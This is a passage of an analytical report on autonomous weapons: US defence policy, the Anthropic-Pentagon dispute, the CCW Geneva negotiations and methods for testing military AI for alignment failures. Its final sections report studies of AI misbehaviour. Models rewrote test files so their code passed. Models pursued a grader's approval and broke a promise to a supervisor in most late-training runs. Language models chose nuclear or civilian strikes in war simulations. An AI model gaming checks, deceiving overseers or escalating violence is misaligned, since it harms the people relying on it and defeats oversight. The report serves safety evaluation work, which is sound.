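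The department argues that slow procedures are themselves dangerous. In January it had issued three memoranda setting out an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). By December the department had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

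Fast reprogramming can also make weapons safer. The 2023 directive requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After the Tornado's loss, a rapid update could have narrowed the criteria Patriot used to identify missiles. But quick fixes still need testing. The standby procedure was a quick fix, and it contributed to the second shootdown.

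### The independent test office

The directive assigns much of its testing work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to be independent of the officials who buy weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether a weapon has met the standards. An earlier director, J. Michael Gilmore, reported after one Patriot test that using the system took more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

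In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, saying some of its work was redundant. The cut leaves fewer independent people to ask whether a test was realistic, or to challenge an assumption like the Army's belief that Patriot crews would catch the computer's mistakes. It may not reduce the number of tests, because the armed services run most of them.

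### Anthropic and the question of who judges reliability

In early 2026 the department fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, partly over who should decide when AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its objection to the weapons would last until its models could ensure that the weapons would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

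On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which banned the company from doing business with military contractors. The Pentagon had six months to remove Claude from its systems. Hours after the designation, according to press reports that Hiebert cites, US forces used Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning in operations in Iran.

The department wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. Its argument was reasonable because an elected government is responsible for how its forces fight, and commanders cannot easily plan around software whose supplier may forbid a mission. A company also knows little about the enemy or the rules of engagement. But Anthropic probably understood its model's weaknesses better than a customer could, and a supplier that doubts its own product is usually worth listening to. Luke Barnes, a New York University researcher quoted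 by Hiebert, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom".

The two sides also appear to have had different standards. Taken literally, Anthropic's condition was that its models must never fire on the wrong people, which no weapon could guarantee. Under the directive, the department should reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which lets officials who want a weapon decide how many mistakes are acceptable. Hiebert doesn't mention either side testing how often Claude would choose the wrong target.

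The department blacklisted Anthropic and reached a deal with OpenAI on the same day. OpenAI's national security chief said the company would supply its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could build them directly into weapons or sensors. That rules out running them on board a drone, for example. But a cloud model can still help plan strikes, as Claude reportedly did, and the directive's testing rules may not apply to that work.

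An independent test office could have settled part of the dispute with Anthropic by running Claude on realistic cases, including friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and showing both sides the error rates. The department would still have had to decide how many errors to accept.

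## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

An American president can order changes to Directive 3000.09 at any time, and the directive binds no other country. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the CCW, the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers, to discuss common rules for autonomous weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible future agreement, but in November the parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on them.

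### From expert meetings to a rolling text

In 2013 the CCW's parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met every year from 2014 to 2016, and then a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), took over. Every CCW party can send a delegation, and the ICRC, academics and campaigners can attend and speak.

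CCW states endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019, including one on legal reviews. In 2023 they asked the GGE to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The group had to report to the CCW's review conference in November 2026.

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Delegates worked from a "rolling text", a draft he kept revising as they debated it. In September 2025, 42 states declared they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026 more than 70 states had said so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns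 for a treaty. They included 66 of the CCW's parties, just over half, but the CCW cannot adopt anything by majority vote.

### How legal reviews became common ground

In the early talks, the governments that spoke most about legal reviews were those most opposed to new binding rules. If existing law is adequate and states already check new weapons against it, a treaty seems unnecessary. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Liivoja, who has sat on government and academic delegations to the GGE, describes how this made supporters of a treaty suspicious of reviews. They also had practical doubts, because few states conduct reviews, fewer publish them, and each state applies its own reading of the law.

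The 2019 principle on reviews repeats Article 36 almost word for word, but it begins "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". This wording let the United States and other states outside Additional Protocol I accept it without conceding that they had a duty to hold reviews. The principle refers to any new weapon without mentioning autonomous ones, partly because some delegations did not want to appear to legitimise them.

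The GGE's 2023 report was more specific, advising reviewers to consider a system's technical performance, its intended use, and the tasks and types of target it might be given. It also encouraged states to share their methods.

Liivoja argues that reviews and a treaty are not alternatives. If states banned unpredictable weapons, someone, usually the state's own reviewer, would still have to decide whether a particular weapon was unpredictable. A mine is simple enough that a lawyer can often check it against the Ottawa definition with little analysis, but an autonomous weapon needs a proper review under almost any rule. Supporters of a treaty could therefore accept reviews as a way to apply it, though opponents could still see reviews as a substitute for one.

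This explains much of the agreement, but agreeing was also easy because neither the 2019 principle nor the 2023 report obliged any government to change how it reviewed weapons. Delegations had more trouble agreeing once the drafts covered when a state should repeat a review and what its tests should establish.

### A definition based on capability

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets this description if an operator sets its target parameters in advance, or if it only destroys objects. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the "definitional core".

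On 4 September 2026, in den Bosch put on record that the group had considered, and not adopted, proposals to make the definition depend on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, in den Bosch said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing".

This avoids the weakness of the laser protocol's "specifically designed" test, because the robot boat would count as an autonomous weapon regardless of the purpose stated in its design documents.

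The definition excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". According to in den Bosch, the people planning or carrying out the attack must have chosen that group themselves, for example a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. If a crew picked out one column of tanks and fired a missile at it, the missile would probably be excluded. A drone sent to destroy any tank in a valley would be covered, even when it misidentifies which vehicles are tanks.

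Software that proposes targets, such as Lavender, falls outside the definition because it does not engage them. The GGE's rules would therefore not apply to it, even if a hurried analyst approved every target it proposed.

### The December 2025 text and the July draft

The December text was provisional, as delegations had agreed to treat nothing as final until they had settled everything. Under it, states "should" hold legal reviews of autonomous weapons and of any later development or modification with "a significant impact" on how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Testing should include realistic simulations of how forces would use the weapon. States should also reduce both unintended bias in the data and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a computer too readily.

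The text was most detailed on human judgement and control. Under it, states should limit a weapon's types of target, area, duration and number of attacks, and be able to switch it off in time. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through "real-time machine learning".

The rule on learning is useful but incomplete. If a weapon's mission is to attack tanks in one valley, the rule forbids it to switch to lorries or move to the next valley on its own. But the weapon could still learn to identify tanks wrongly while its mission stayed the same.

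The December text prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. This prohibition is related to predictability and explainability, which the text did not require, but it concerns the result of an attack more than how the system reaches it. The draft report that in den Bosch circulated in July 2026 went further. According to a working paper on the draft (ICRC, 2026), paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC wanted states to keep these requirements.

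### What changed in September

The GGE's final session opened on 31 August. On the morning of Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch circulated a new draft and explained the changes. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the explanation.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Drafts of July to September 2026 |
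|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | States "should" hold them | States "must" hold them, in accordance with their own obligations |
| Modifications | Review those with a significant impact on targeting or effects | Still included on 3 September, but the United States refused to accept it |
| Testing | Tests and realistic simulations | Kept, with arguments over wording and purpose |
| Predictability and explainability | No explicit requirement | Both in the July draft; explainability removed on 3 September |
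| Human judgement and control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The word "human" no longer stood before "control" |
| Making and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Removed on 3 September |

The largest deletion was the paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language. In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken duties states already had, so he removed the whole paragraph. At least nine delegations, including those of Germany, Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, regretted this. Germany said it would still treat the matter as part of any future negotiations.

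The reasoning was careful, but the result is odd. The new draft would prohibit states from using unlawful autonomous weapons without discouraging them from building and selling such weapons, whereas the laser protocol at least prohibits transfers.

### The dispute over repeating a review

The September draft strengthened the December text on legal reviews by changing "should" to "must". Three delegations asked for changes to this passage that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States proposed deleting "must". Türkiye asked the group to restore "as appropriate" from an earlier draft and to remove "study, development, acquisition or adoption", because that phrase came from Article 36 of a protocol Türkiye has not joined. India wanted the text to refer to states' "existing" obligations. Panama replied that the draft already tied each state's duty to its own obligations,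 which seems right.

The clause on modifications faced stronger opposition. The American delegate said that the United States "cannot accept it", and referred to concerns it had explained at earlier meetings. Russia wanted a subparagraph, apparently the same one, deleted as redundant. Britain objected more narrowly that the draft would have a reviewer ask whether the modification complied with IHL, when the useful question is whether forces can still use the modified weapon lawfully.

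Brazil called the paragraph "absolutely central" and suggested returning to earlier US language, which focused on substantial changes to the circumstances in which forces could lawfully use the weapon.

Directive 3000.09 already requires lawyers to review the weapons the Department of Defense modifies, so practice alone does not easily explain the American objection. The objection fits better with the long-standing American view that such reviews are good policy but not a legal duty.

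### Predictable, traceable, but no longer explainable

The September draft kept reliability, predictability and traceability but removed explainability. In den Bosch said that some delegations did not regard these terms as agreed concepts in IHL. Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru were among the delegations that regretted the removal.

The United States preferred to delete the whole subparagraph, though it was willing to keep working on the concepts. Israel also supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Türkiye wanted a qualifier such as "reasonably" before "predictable", arguing that absolute predictability is "not a realistic technical standard for learning systems".

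Türkiye made a fair point, which Pakistan accepted, that no tester can guarantee how a complex system will behave in every battle. But that is a reason to qualify the word rather than remove it. Switzerland asked how a commander could assess the likely harm to civilians without being able to predict what the weapon would do. Pakistan added that nobody could be held accountable for an attack without a way to trace what had happened.

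A representative of Nottingham University offered the group a definition of each term, which also addressed Israel's complaint that the terms were vague. Traceability would mean recording and keeping a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone could reconstruct them later. Explainability would mean understanding all three under foreseeable conditions of use. These definitions are still general, but an engineer could start to write tests from them.

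The United States also wanted the paragraphs on testing and bias to state that the purpose of these measures was compliance with IHL. Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland were open to this, though Switzerland pointed out that the measures might be useful for other purposes. A state that tested only for legal compliance might not look for mistakes like the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft.

### Control, feasibility and incidents

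Delegations discussed the paragraphs on human control in a private session that evening, so the public record shows only their opening positions. Under the draft, people should consider various factors "as feasible" when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka wanted "as feasible" removed because it could turn a duty into a matter of operational preference. Stop Killer Robots feared that states would treat the detailed measures, such as limits on area and duration, as optional.

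The draft removed "human" before "control", which would make it easier for a government to count an automatic safety mechanism as control. The Nottingham representative wanted the word put back. Stop Killer Robots thought the draft still recognised that control is something people do, which is a natural reading of the text.

At least one change strengthened the text. The draft had asked states to reduce bias only "as feasible", and Britain, Switzerland, Belgium and Norway objected. The United States then suggested dropping the qualifier, Britain agreed, and the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed it.

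Another change could make faults harder to find after an attack. The December text said states "must" have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken IHL, and for acting on them. The September draft left out investigation and reporting because in den Bosch wanted to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. Britain pointed out that the sentence no longer made clear what the mechanisms were for. The United States and Britain preferred "need to" over "must", and Russia wanted states only to be "encouraged" to have the mechanisms.

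Russia also made a proposal that would have strengthened the text. It wanted to restore a passage from the GGE's 2019 report under which states would consider risks including "unintended engagements" and "loss of control of the system" during design, testing and deployment. South Korea thought the passage worth considering. Russia cited old reports partly because it did not want the latest text to displace them, but this passage would have covered alignment failures more directly than most of the new draft.

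### The report of 4 September

On Friday evening, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock" and sent delegates to another room to finish their work. They adopted the report by consensus that night. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

Two speeches indicate what the final negotiations had changed. In the first, shortly before the final session, Türkiye placed legal reviews in paragraph 37, which had been in paragraph 38 the day before, and referred to the recommendations as paragraph 46. In Thursday's draft the elements alone had run to paragraph 47, so at least two paragraphs had been removed or merged with others. Türkiye also listed the first two prohibitions among the paragraphs that used "must". This suggests that negotiators had accepted Russia's stylistic request to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not be used".

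In den Bosch gave the second speech a few days later, when he presented the report to the committee preparing the review conference. The transcript is part of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report required control and human judgement, and required that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. Neither speech mentioned the clause on modifications, so only the wording of the adopted report can show whether the clause survived the American objection.

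Türkiye's statement was mainly about the word "must". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. In its view, "must" reflects only the duties each state already has. Türkiye would therefore review weapons under its own obligations, which do not include Article 36. It also denied that the wording showed what customary law requires.

Other delegations had already said that the text was not a treaty, so much of this was uncontroversial. But Türkiye also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. If other states take the same view, an ally or inspector who suspects a fault in a learned system will not be able to use this text to request the code or data that would help most.

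Austria told the preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and blamed a few delegations for last-minute changes, but it still called the common understanding "no minor feat". Norway had described Thursday's draft as a "razor-thin landing zone". The group had at least agreed on a definition, after failing to do so for a decade, and on some accompanying rules.

### Votes in the General Assembly

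Supporters of a treaty have done better in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It adopted another a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

In 2025, 156 states backed a third resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). It called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The final version, UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, also reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with IHL.

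These votes show broad support for doing something about autonomous weapons, but they overstate support for a treaty. A government can vote for future negotiation without having decided what it would accept, and the resolutions are not binding.

### Positions before the review conference

Russia told the preparatory committee in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war in some respects, and thought states should decide for themselves how to keep these weapons under human control. It wanted the GGE to continue as a forum for discussion and opposed moving the subject to another body.

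China welcomed the GGE's report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. It did not say whether the mandate should be to negotiate a treaty.

European governments differed. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support and preserve the September consensus. In the GGE, France had stressed that the elements were not a treaty and that delegations could refine them later.

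The ICRC wanted a treaty that went beyond the GGE's text. Its working paper reviewing the July draft proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or warships. A bridge or a house can become a lawful target because of how the enemy uses it, but a sensor rarely provides enough knowledge of the situation to recognise this.

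The second restriction would have helped with the robot boat only if its sensors worked. The rule would forbid firing on a pilot launch, which is not military by nature, but a boat that had learned to treat anything approaching its tanker as a threat would fire anyway.

### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). On Wednesday the ICRC issued a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. By the midpoint of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

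The conference was due to end on Friday but ran into Saturday morning. Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. The parties instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both American and Russian opposition for the failure to get a treaty mandate.

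The expert group will keep drafting until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Because the group works by consensus, any government that opposes a treaty can block that recommendation too.

### Progress or delay?

Critics called the outcome a failure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, described it as "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, pointed out that armies are already using the technology. Ziegler (2026) was milder in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but also thought little had been achieved.

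There is a case for more optimism, because the previous mandate was to formulate elements and the new one is to produce an instrument. "Elaborate" is also a normal word for drafting a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted it five years later.

But unlike the cybercrime mandate, which named a convention from the start, this one leaves the type of instrument open. The September session also gives little reason to expect quick agreement, because delegations spent much of Thursday afternoon debating individual verbs. The critics are probably right that a binding protocol by 2028 is unlikely. The drafting could still be useful if it produces clearer standards for testing and review, which governments can adopt without a treaty.

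Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as the governments behind the mine and cluster munition treaties did. Ninety-eight states would be a strong start. They could ban weapons that target people and set rules for their own weapons reviews, but the treaty would probably not include Russia or the United States. Negotiating it would also take effort away from the CCW, where those two governments are at least still discussing common rules.

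### Which provisions could reveal an alignment failure?

An alignment failure can stay hidden because the system works well in every case its designers have seen. Some of the provisions discussed in Geneva would help expose such a failure if states applied them.

The clause on modifications would be the most useful for software that changes. The retrained tank recogniser found many more armoured vehicles but also mistook far more farm trailers for tanks. That is surely a significant impact on how the weapon identifies targets, so the December wording would require a review, even though the engineers saw only an improvement. A reviewer who asked for results by type of vehicle would find the problem with trailers. The alternative wording that Brazil recalled might not require a review, because the engineers could say that the circumstances of lawful use had not changed.

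Realistic testing could reveal the robot boat's flaw if testers include civilian traffic as well as enemy vessels. Russia's proposed wording, which was simpler than the chair's, refers to simulations "in the expected operational environments". If the navy expects to escort ships through a busy strait, a realistic simulation would include tankers larger than the supply ship, and the boat would follow one of them instead.

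The records from the exercises would show nothing wrong, because the boat stayed beside the right ship, but traceability would help once the boat was on patrol. Suppose that on its first patrol it drifts towards a tanker for ten minutes, fires at nobody and returns when the tanker leaves. An engineer could work out from the records that it had been guarding the larger vessel. Even the December text would not have required anyone to check, because its paragraph on incidents covered only possible violations of IHL. States could fix this by also investigating cases where a weapon departs from its task without hurting anyone.

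Explainability would have helped earlier than either. If engineers had been able to show that the boat was responding to a ship's size and not its identity, they would have found the fault before the boat left harbour. Engineers may not be able to do this reliably for a complex system, but if they had been required to try, reviewers would at least have been aware of what they did not know.

The limits on area, duration and number of attacks would reduce the damage the fault could do, but would not reveal it. Being able to switch the boat off would also reduce the damage, but would reveal the fault only if someone asked why the operator had to do so.

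The new mandate gives delegations until 2028 to restore some of the removed text. The reference to explainability will be difficult to restore because many governments objected to the terms around it. The 2019 passage on unintended engagements and loss of control may be easier, because every CCW party has accepted it once and Russia has already asked for it to be restored.

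## Which alignment failures testing can find before fielding

Delegates in Geneva called for realistic testing but did not say which faults testers should look for. An AI system can depart from its makers' intentions in several ways, and a test that finds one kind of failure may miss another.

Testers have five main methods. In a scenario search, people or software work through many combinations of circumstances to find ones in which the system does harm. Testers can also change a condition that stayed the same in training, such as the season. In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy or tries in other ways to provoke a failure. Simulation lets testers run missions that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of a trained system to work out what its behaviour depends on.

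| Failure | Cause | Test most likely to reveal it | What that test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification error | The rule or score leaves out part of what people meant | Scenario search and adversarial testing, with people judging the results | Circumstances nobody listed, and harm the judges overlook |
| Learned shortcut in target recognition | An irrelevant detail goes with the right answer in the training pictures | Shifted conditions, changing one detail at a time | Details nobody thought to change |
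| Goal misgeneralisation | Two different goals earn the same score in training | Simulations in which the two goals conflict | Rival goals nobody imagined |
| Seeking the grader's approval | Training rewards whatever the grader scores highly | Retraining copies of the model with opposite information about the grader | Models that do not absorb the new information or that recognise it as false |
| Different behaviour under test | The model picks up signs of a test | Realistic simulation checked against records of real use, with help from interpretability | Rare events with no real records to copy |

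### What a clean test record proves

If a weapon fails in a fraction p of missions and trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials, as it did for self-destructing mines.

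If the weapon fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in all to support the same limit. If engineers then correct the fault, the testers will have run the earlier trials on a version the army will not use.

The calculation holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the army runs its 3,000 trials in clear air without a failure, but 5 per cent of real missions take place in thick smoke, where the weapon fails 20 per cent of the time. Even if it never fails anywhere else, its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 per cent, which is ten times the limit the testers calculated.

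More trials in clear air would only make the testers more confident. After 30,000 of them, the calculated upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, but the real rate would still be 1 in 100. Just 14 trials in smoke would have about a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If nobody had thought of smoke, a representative sample of 300 missions, drawn at random from real operations, would do almost as well, because about 15 of them would include it.

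Independent trials are also hard to achieve. A fixed image recogniser gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so 3,000 repeats count as one trial. Language models pose a different problem, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 9,514 prompts, running each prompt five times per model. The prompts were made by varying the countries and wording in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. On prompts about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

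If a model chooses a nuclear option in one run out of five, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. Repeating the question makes a miss less likely, but it is no substitute for asking varied questions. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers but used the scenario as their unit of analysis, because answers to versions of the same scenario tend to be alike.

A model can answer consistently and still be unsafe. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

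### Rules that leave something out

Patriot would have passed any test that only checked whether its computer followed the missile criteria. To find a specification error, someone has to judge the results against the rule's purpose.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained on coding problems. The training rewarded any solution that passed a set of automatic checks. Both models learned to change the files containing the checks. These solutions scored as successes, but a programmer reading the files would have seen the problem.

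The same approach would work for software trained to propose targets that analysts approve. Testers would learn nothing new from the approval rate, so they could plant cases in which the right decision depends on an awkward detail, such as a family living on the ground floor, and check whether the software includes that detail in its proposal. A second group of analysts with the full files could then judge the same proposals.

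Scenario search is useful when a fault depends on a combination of ordinary circumstances. Twenty factors with two settings each, such as whether an aircraft is descending and whether its transponder works, have more than a million combinations. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of settings for every pair of factors, and would expose any fault that always appears when two particular settings coincide. Faults that need three settings, or that appear only sometimes, take more tests.

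An adversarial team can search for failures more efficiently by concentrating on the cases that seem most likely to go wrong. Because the team chooses hard cases on purpose, ten failures in 100 attempts do not imply that the weapon has a 10 per cent failure rate. For the same reason, 100 attempts without a failure do not justify an upper limit of 3 per cent on that rate. They show only that this team, with the time and ideas it had, did not find a way to make the weapon fail.

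### Shortcuts in target recognition

In 2018 researchers found that software for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. If one hospital treats many more pneumonia patients than another, the software can score well by identifying the hospital, without learning much about the disease.

A target recogniser could learn something similar. If an army collects most of its pictures of enemy tanks in winter and most of its pictures of tractors in summer, the recogniser may learn that vehicles on snow are tanks. Engineers usually hold back some of the pictures for testing, but those pictures would have the same pattern, so the recogniser would pass.

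To find out whether a classifier is relying on snow to identify tanks, testers have to show it tanks on grass and tractors on snow. If its answer changes when only the snow is removed, it is relying on the snow. Testers can also vary the weather, camera, height and background one at a time, but each test depends on someone suspecting that the feature matters. These tests could all miss a classifier's reliance on a quirk of the drone's lens.

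Some software highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. If it highlights a patch of snow, that is a useful warning that the recogniser is relying on the background. Highlighting the vehicle is less reassuring, because it does not show which feature of the vehicle mattered. When the retrained recogniser mistakes a loaded farm trailer for a disguised tank, the software would probably highlight the load, which is in the same place as the tyres on a disguised tank.

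Testers also need to test the version of a model that troops will use. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 military scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Some tests left out between 20 and 80 per cent of the tactical information. Others used compressed models, which an army might need in order to run them on portable equipment. The compression stored each numerical setting in four bits, which allows only 16 different values. Performance fell sharply in both cases. Small models designed for portable equipment broke legal rules at rates approaching 70 per cent, while the best commercial models mostly complied.

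These were text models, not image recognisers, and a compressed model may give worse answers because it is less capable, which would not be an alignment failure. Even so, a good result for the full model in a data centre is weak evidence about a compressed copy on a vehicle.

### Goals that come apart in new conditions

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from 2022 experiments with a video game called CoinRun. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. They only had to move the coin to reveal this.

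They knew what to move, however, whereas the engineers of the robot boat would have to notice that the supply ship was always the largest vessel in the exercises. Software could help them by searching the training records for anything that never varied. It might show that the supply ship was also always the slowest vessel, or the first to leave port. For each such feature, the engineers could run a simulation in which a different ship had it. This would find the boat's fault only if someone had recorded the ships' sizes.

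In simulations of international crises, a language model's behaviour can depend heavily on conditions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, with no predictable pattern. It is therefore risky to test only a few scenarios that look dangerous.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. These percentages appear to correspond to one game out of six and eight out of eight, counting both sides when the model played itself. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have judged it cautious, and its opponents misjudged it in much the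 same way.

The numbers are small, but chance does not easily explain a difference this large. The cause is less certain, because the scenarios in which Payne set deadlines also differed from the rest in other ways.

Behaviour can also change during a single simulation. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 for each of three models. Over 14 turns, the models chose from 30 actions, including strikes on military targets, on infrastructure shared by soldiers and civilians, and on purely civilian places such as hospitals. At least one strike on a civilian object occurred in 16.7 per cent of simulations with Google's Gemini 2.5, about a third with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 66.7 per cent with Meta's Llama 3.1.

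The choices became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or shared target a casualty value based on past attacks. The average value of the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have understated the danger. A test with few runs could have missed it altogether, since ten simulations at Gemini's rate would have about a 16 per cent chance of including no civilian strike.

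All three models are now old. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Neither this experiment nor Payne's proves that a model had learned the wrong goal, because nobody had first trained the models for a particular military job. But both give good reason to make simulations longer and more varied.

They also suggest that written questions alone are not enough to test a model. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) contains 519 prompts based on the US law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules. Prompts like these can show whether a model correctly states that it must not attack a hospital, but the model might still attack one late in a simulated war that its side is losing.

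### Seeking the grader's approval

During training, a grader, often another program, scores a model's answers, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model act alike and get the same test results.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the Højmark study on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives a simple example. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

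The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour changes with what it has learned about its grader's preferences. A capable model may suspect a trick if it is told these preferences directly, so they retrained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as if certain facts were true. They made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

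The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show a behaviour. If a coding style appears in 80 per cent of answers when the grader likes it and in 30 per cent when the other party likes it, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. The test gives the two parties opposing preferences because a model told only about the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

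The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. But the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

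Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

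Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance cannot explain the late version's gap. An ordinary honesty test with a grader known to value honesty would have caught that version breaking its promise in only 9 per cent of runs.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, it did not clearly do so for the model trained to please users. They also tried the method on the two Redwood models that had learned to change their checks. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the other, compared with 2.

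This is good evidence that training can make a model follow its grader more closely, at least on these tasks. But it comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. A result near zero would also be hard to interpret, because the invented documents might not have worked.

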